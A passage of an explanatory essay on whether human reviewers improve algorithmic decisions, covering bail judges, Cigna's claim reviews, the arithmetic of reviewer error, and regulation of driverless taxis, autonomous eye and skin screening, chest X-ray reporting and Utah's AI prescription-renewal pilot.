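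A reviewer with the same information as the machine can add little unless they use it better. Even extra information isn't always enough to improve decisions. Nearly all the bail judges saw facts that the points system ignored, such as a defendant's address or the details of the charge. The best judges used these facts to improve on the system, but the others gave too much weight to facts that predicted very little, such as an out-of-state address.

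Reviewers also respond to the consequences they might face for disagreeing with a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright argues that this happened because a judge takes less of the blame for a mistake when her decision matches the recommendation.

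Elections also seem to affect whether judges follow recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges standing for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. If a bank's managers want fewer overrides, its officers will probably make fewer.

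### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Some human reviewers spend almost no time on each case. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. When they didn't match, the software passed the claim to a doctor to sign the refusal. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could sign 50 refusals in about ten seconds.

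Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from getting care. Patients may still have had to pay for tests they expected their insurance to cover.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans. The patients argued that the plans promised a decision by a medical director and that software had made it instead. A judge must assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

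A doctor can't read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so if that average is right, the signatures did almost nothing to correct the software's errors. The average doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong, since a mismatch between two codes can be a good reason not to pay.

### A reviewer who adds more errors than he removes

Review can make decisions worse even if the reviewer is careful and catches many of the machine's errors. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 40 per cent of the errors, or 80, but also wrongly reverses 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 errors. The total rises from 200 to 218.

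The reviewer is right about 99 per cent of the correct decisions, and the organisation can truthfully say that he rescued 80 people. He does harm overall because he has 49 chances to spoil a correct decision for every chance to fix a wrong one. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors he catches and *f* the share of correct decisions he wrongly reverses, he reduces the number of errors only if

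*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes the machine.

| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

This reviewer stops being useful when the machine's error rate falls below about 2.4 per cent, even if he works just as well as before. In practice he might get worse as the machine improves, since he would see fewer errors and expect them less.

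Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. Suppose the 10,000 cases are refusals of disability benefit. The reviewer restores benefits to 80 people who should have had them and grants benefits to 98 who should not. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.23 times as much harm as an undeserved payment, his work is worthwhile even though it increases the total number of errors. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher. It is less obvious that review would be worthwhile for bank loans, because approving the wrong applicant can leave her with a debt she can't repay.

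### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Wilson and colleagues quote his view that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He found that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption.

He argues that the reviewers achieve little, and also that requiring them may leave the public worse off than having no rule. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm would normally have to defend it. If the law lets the agency answer that a person checks every decision, it may never have to show that the algorithm is good enough. Oversight rules can then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

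Whether Green's argument is right depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight rule. If it would have abandoned the algorithm, the rule did harm by making the algorithm acceptable. If it would have let the algorithm run alone, as Michigan did with its fraud findings, even a weak reviewer might have prevented some of the damage. The argument is therefore most convincing where the public would not accept full automation, as with prison sentences, and less convincing for routine decisions that an agency could automate without much protest.

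Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the oversight it proposes works, and would let the public examine and reject its case. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly recommends relying on human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

A reviewer who fails such a test may still be worth keeping for another reason, such as giving people a hearing. But an agency that keeps a reviewer for that reason should say so and not count the reviewer as protection against mistakes.

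### Sending people only some of the cases

In the example above, the reviewer did harm because he checked thousands of decisions that were already correct. Suppose the software can pick out the 1,000 cases it is least sure about, and these contain 120 of its 200 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those, he fixes 48 errors and adds about 9, which reduces the total from 200 to about 161. He could also spend ten times as long on each case, which might make him more accurate.

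The evidence for this approach is promising but limited. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for X-rays, but they calculated the benefit and didn't test it in a hospital. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. Their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to establish a gain.

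A large Swedish trial of breast screening, with results from 2025, gives better evidence. AI sorted the mammograms of about 53,000 women by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in a similar group whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. They also did 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, so it doesn't show how well the AI would have done by itself.

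Selective referral depends on the machine assigning low confidence to the cases it gets wrong. Software that miscalculates a score, as in Allegheny County, may assign high confidence to the wrong result, and those cases would never reach a reviewer. In the X-ray experiment, uncertain estimates made radiologists less accurate, which suggests hiding the machine's estimates from reviewers in the cases referred to them. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, an operator can't leave the easy ones to the machine, but can give reviewers more time for the hard ones.

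### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first tend to use it as a starting point. One remedy is to have them record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. Participants who used these methods followed wrong advice less often than those who only received the advice with an explanation. They also disliked the methods that worked best, so a bank that lets its officers choose their own software would probably end up without those methods.

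Judging before seeing the AI's answer helps only if people defer to the AI too much. The radiologists deferred too little, and a doctor who has already made a diagnosis may be even less willing to accept that the AI is right. In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed each patient without the AI and later diagnosed the same patient with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. They designed this part to check their other results, not to test a remedy, but it gives no sign that judging first would have helped the radiologists diagnose better with the AI.

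The method also takes more time, because the officer has to work through each file before he sees any advice. An officer with 72 seconds for each file couldn't do this, so a rule that required a recorded first opinion would have the advantage of forcing the bank to give him more time or fewer files.

### Planting cases with known answers

Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Practice alone may not make up for the lack of feedback. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

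An organisation can give reviewers feedback by mixing in test cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this by projecting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they noticed them. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that people got better at spotting rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and feedback followed each picture. Looking for a knife in a suitcase is simpler than judging a loan application, so the benefit may not carry over.

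Test cases would also show whether the reviewer reduces errors, provided there are enough of them. If a bank plants 50 wrong recommendations and the officer catches 20, his catch rate is about 40 per cent, give or take 14 points. His rate of wrong reversals has to be measured more precisely. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, an officer who catches 40 per cent of those errors reduces the total only if he wrongly reverses fewer than about 0.8 per cent of correct decisions. If he reversed 10 out of 1,000 correct test cases, his true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, so the bank still wouldn't know whether he was reducing errors or adding to them. It would need several thousand correct test cases to find out. A large lender could collect that many in a few weeks, but a small town's permit office might need more than a decade.

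## Where machines may lawfully act alone, and what replaced the human

Cases with known answers can show whether a human reviewer is useful, and enough of them can show that a machine is safe without one. Regulators have accepted such evidence for driverless taxis and for software that screens eyes for disease, and Utah is collecting it for prescription renewals. The person whom the law used to require in these fields had proved their competence, answered for mistakes, noticed when something went wrong, and gave people someone to complain to. Replacing that person requires proof that the machine performs well, a named party that answers for it, monitoring, and a way to challenge a result or get compensation.

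### Who answers when a British car drives itself

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car for self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone controlling it or watching the road, ready to step in. A car may pass this test on motorways but fail it on country lanes. Parliament has to approve the safety principles behind the test. These principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

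Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the company that wrote the software. This entity needs a good reputation and sound finances, and it is responsible for keeping the car up to the standard.

Suppose Priya reads her email on the motorway while her car drives itself, and the car breaks the speed limit. She is the "user-in-charge" because she is sitting where she could take over, but she isn't guilty of an offence for how the car drives. The law still treats her as the driver in other respects, so she can't be drunk. If the car asks her to take over, it must give her enough time and keep driving safely meanwhile. Her immunity normally ends when that time runs out, but the car must still cope safely if she doesn't respond. If it fails to, she isn't guilty of an offence that results. The Act therefore keeps her out of the "moral crumple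 zone", where people take the blame for machines they barely control.

The government can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The Act defines an infraction as anything that would have been an offence if a person had been driving, regardless of that person's state of mind, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can be guilty. The company may also have to pay a penalty. Withholding safety information is a crime for which managers can be personally liable.

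If a taxi has nobody at the wheel, a licensed operator must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. Running a driverless car without such an operator is an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone. Under an Act of 2018, the car's insurer compensates injured people without waiting for fault to be settled, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

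Most of this has not yet taken effect. The UK Parliament's *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024) shows that Priya's immunity was not in force when the Act passed in May 2024. Carrilho reported in September 2026 that the government aimed to implement the Act fully in 2027.

### American rules and the dispute over safety operators

The US government regulates how companies build cars, while the states decide who may operate them. In California, a company needs a permit from the motor vehicle department to run driverless cars, and another from the utilities commission to charge passengers. Texas used to let companies start without a permit, but a law passed in 2025 has required them to have state authorisation since May 2026. Under Texas traffic law, the owner of the driving system is treated as the driver.

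California was slower to decide who answers for a driverless car's traffic violations. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, for an illegal U-turn, but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine, but through it the department that issues the permits learns what happened.

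New York has allowed tests of self-driving cars only with a licensed person in the car, and unions want similar rules elsewhere. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require a person in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bills. Supporters argued that they would protect jobs and other road users. Governor Newsom vetoed both, and said of the first that the motor vehicle department could already set safety rules.

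A company may also keep a person when the law doesn't require one. Aurora began running trucks in Texas with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, although Aurora said the truck could drive safely without one.

A person who only watches is a weak safeguard when the software drives well nearly all the time. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about operators who stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

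Regulators depend more on what the company tells them when a car has no driver. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Cruise eventually admitted giving the federal safety agency a false report that left out the dragging.

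### The safety record of driverless taxis

The most recent figures come from Waymo itself and cover more than 270 million miles that its taxis had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers, the taxis were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 841, which implies that its taxis had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

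Waymo has an interest in these results, but there are outside checks on them. The company has to report crashes to the federal safety agency, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Waymo says an earlier paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

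The taxis drive only on city roads that the company has mapped, so the figures are weak evidence about driving on a snowy mountain pass. Waymo's taxis also haven't driven far enough to show how often driverless cars kill people. Driving in America leads to a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would have led to only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

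Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A British regulator would have to compare the car with a careful and competent driver, which is a harder test, but an 82 per cent reduction is large enough that the car could still pass.

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that hurts no one. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Such a recall corrects every car at once, which training cannot do for human drivers, but the district had already seen more violations after an earlier fix.

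### Eye screening without a doctor's interpretation

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. According to Retinal Physician, it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software produces either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to come back in 12 months.

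The company had to show in advance that this worked. According to Innolitics, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, and 819 of them had results that could be fully analysed. Experts at a reading centre used wider photographs and detailed scans of the retina to establish who had the disease. The software detected 87.4 per cent of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.9 to 92.9 per cent.

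At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software will miss about 13 of them and send about 95 healthy people to a specialist. The trial compared the software with thresholds fixed beforehand, 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity, rather than with doctors, and the software beat both thresholds. Many of the patients it now screens would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, so a specialist's performance might have been the wrong standard.

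The permission is narrow. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits IDx-DR to adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy and to one model of camera, and allows its sale only to physicians or on their order. The FDA also warns patients not to rely on it for any other disease. An eye doctor looking at the same photograph might notice signs of glaucoma, and that chance is lost when the software acts alone.

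IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's errors and took out malpractice insurance. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has wanted every developer of autonomous diagnostic systems to do the same, because the doctor who orders the test cannot check the result. A doctor who uses the software on the wrong patient or ignores a referral is still responsible for that mistake.

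### Skin lesions and chest X-rays in Europe

British hospitals use software called DERM to assess moles and other skin marks that might be cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes a three-year conditional recommendation while the health service gathers more evidence. If DERM classifies a mark as benign, it can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a clinician looking at the picture. An NHS dermatologist reviews any mark it classifies as cancerous or pre-cancerous.

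During those three years, a health professional must also check the results of patients with black or brown skin. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, this is because skin cancer is rarer in these groups and DERM's performance is less certain. The check exists because of doubts about accuracy and could end if better data removed those doubts, so it isn't a residual human step.

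DERM has the European Union's Class III mark, which requires the strictest scrutiny for medical devices. In June 2026 its maker, Skin Analytics, presented a version for ordinary smartphones that needs neither a hospital appointment nor a second review, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* gives sensitivities between 94.6 and 98.1 per cent, depending on the type of lesion. All the paper's authors work for Skin Analytics. Figures from routine care are also hard to check, because few people with a benign result have a biopsy, and a missed cancer may be found much later or at another hospital.

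ChestLink does something similar for chest X-rays. If it finds with high confidence that an image shows nothing that needs attention, it writes the report and no radiologist sees the image. A radiologist reads all the others. A hospital first runs it on a year or two of old X-rays to see how many it could have cleared, and Oxipit, its maker, expects it to handle 15 to 40 per cent of daily reporting. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports that the company also claims 99 per cent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors in more than 500,000 pilot X-rays.

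The EU's device rules allow Oxipit to sell ChestLink for this purpose, but European radiation law may still require a person. A 2013 directive gives a qualified practitioner clinical responsibility for every medical use of radiation, including evaluation of the result. The directive doesn't explicitly require the practitioner to look at each image, but countries can set stricter rules. Oxipit acknowledges in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* that a radiologist ordinarily has to write the final report even when an X-ray is normal.

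DERM assesses moles from photographs, so radiation law doesn't apply to it. A patient with a suspicious mole can therefore get an all-clear from software alone, while a patient with a normal chest X-ray may need a radiologist's report, a difference that has little to do with which program is more reliable.

### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

A 2024 Utah law lets a state office temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement under this law with Doctronic, whose AI system talks to patients about their health, and the pilot began around the turn of the year.

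Utah's AI system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most are low-risk. The list also includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be dangerous for someone who has had a heart attack since the last prescription.

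A patient proves who she is and photographs the label on her medicine. The software compares the label with a national database of prescriptions, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) removes human approval in three phases. Doctors check the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent each month. According to iatroX, a later amendment requires 250 prescriptions in each drug group, plus the state's approval, before that group can move to the next phase.

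A sample of 250 is small for detecting rare harm. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. If they found none among 1,250, the upper limit would be about 0.24 per cent. The amendment helps because a safe record with antihistamines is little evidence that flecainide renewals are safe.

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, and the agreement leaves patients free to sue. Mello says it is unclear whether the company will bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs, because few people have yet brought the question to court. In the last phase, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who never reviewed it, and the state has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software decided.

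### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time.

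Out of 1,000 renewal requests, the software would approve 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of those, and about 22 would still lack any doctor's approval after the second review. Human approval stopped these 22 or so renewals, which full automation would send to the pharmacy. The software would refer the other 280 requests to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of the referrals needlessly cautious.

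The 97 per cent approval rate is biased in the system's favour, because only disagreements went to a second doctor, whose opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the information that its software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a heart attack, the software and the doctor would both miss it. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record, which might reveal such an omission.

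Agreement with doctors also measures how well the system predicts their judgement, not patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system.

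The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check whether the drug still works and the dose is still right. Without that check, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused to suspend the pilot, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

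That answer holds only for the first phase, which the pilot was still in after seven months. The board had also objected that nobody consulted it beforehand, and the state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compared the software with a careful doctor. Doctronic claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any patient contact, and if so, its questions may be more thorough than usual practice. Neither side has published a comparison with ordinary renewals in Utah.

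Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) raises the further problem that the doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know her patient has renewed it elsewhere. Mello warns that permission for one use tends to spread to others. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle already hopes that AI will prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections, which would require it to diagnose patients as well as renew prescriptions.

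### What took over from the person

| | Driverless taxis | Eye screening with IDx-DR | Prescription renewals in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse a mistake? | Not a death or serious injury | Often, if a later screening finds the disease in time | Often, if someone notices before the drug does harm |
| How soon does it show? | Usually at once | After months or years | After days or months, or never |
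| How can anyone measure performance? | Crashes and traffic violations | Experts' readings of better images | Mostly agreement with doctors |
| Who answers? | The company, with insurance | The maker for the software, the doctor for misuse | Doctronic, though courts haven't tested this |
| What does a person still do? | Helps cars that get stuck | Takes the photographs and treats the disease | Approves every renewal at first, then checks samples |
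| How can someone object? | By claiming compensation | By seeing an eye doctor | By asking for a doctor |

Driving has gone furthest without a human, even though its mistakes are the hardest to reverse, so reversibility alone doesn't determine where machines may act alone. Driverless cars quickly produce a lot of evidence, and people largely agree on what counts as a bad result. A regulator can compare crash rates within months and take the cars off the road if the rates rise. The decisions in Utah's pilot are less dangerous, but there is weaker evidence that they are right.

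### Dismissal, benefits and sentencing

Naming someone to answer for automated decisions about jobs, benefits or prison would be easy. A law could make an employer insure against wrongful dismissals by its software, or require a benefits agency to publish how often appeals succeed. Proving that the software decides correctly is harder, because someone has to know which decisions are right.

Benefits decisions often combine questions that have a right answer with questions of judgment. A claimant's earnings in March have a right answer, and comparing a few hundred of Robodebt's calculations with payslips would have exposed its error before anyone received a demand. Whether a claimant with back pain is fit for work is a matter of judgment. Suppose two experienced examiners decide the same 1,000 claims and agree about income in 980 but about fitness for work in only 750. Software that agrees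 with one of them about fitness in 750 claims does so as often as the other examiner, but nobody can say which of the 250 disagreements are mistakes. A regulator could accept that result, as Utah may do for renewals, but it would only be certifying that the software decides claims much as examiners do.

An employer who dismisses a worker also never finds out how she would have done if she had stayed. British employment tribunals ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her for the reason given, so more than one answer can be acceptable. Developers could test software against past rulings, but workers who never went to a tribunal would be missing from the data, and a program that always chose the harshest lawful option would pass.

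Sentencing is harder still, since people disagree about what a sentence is for. A program might reduce reoffending by giving shoplifters five years, because they can't shoplift while in prison. Someone who thinks punishment should fit the crime would call that a failure, and no amount of data could settle the disagreement.

Driving involves contested values too, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for quicker journeys. Under the British Act, Parliament approves the safety principles before any car qualifies. Legislators could do the same for criminal sentences by fixing how much each factor counts. The software would then have right answers to find, but judges would lose the discretion that lets them deal with cases nobody foresaw.

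Appeals could make up for some of the missing proof if they came early enough. A benefits agency could keep paying until a person had heard the claimant's appeal, and an employer could suspend a worker on full pay. Both would cost money, and the agency might not recover what it had paid to people who lost their appeals. Nobody can give back months in prison, so a defendant would need a hearing before the sentence began. The appeal judge would have to decide what purpose the sentence should serve, which the software couldn't settle. Most defendants facing prison would have reason to ask for such a hearing, so the court might need nearly as many judges as before.
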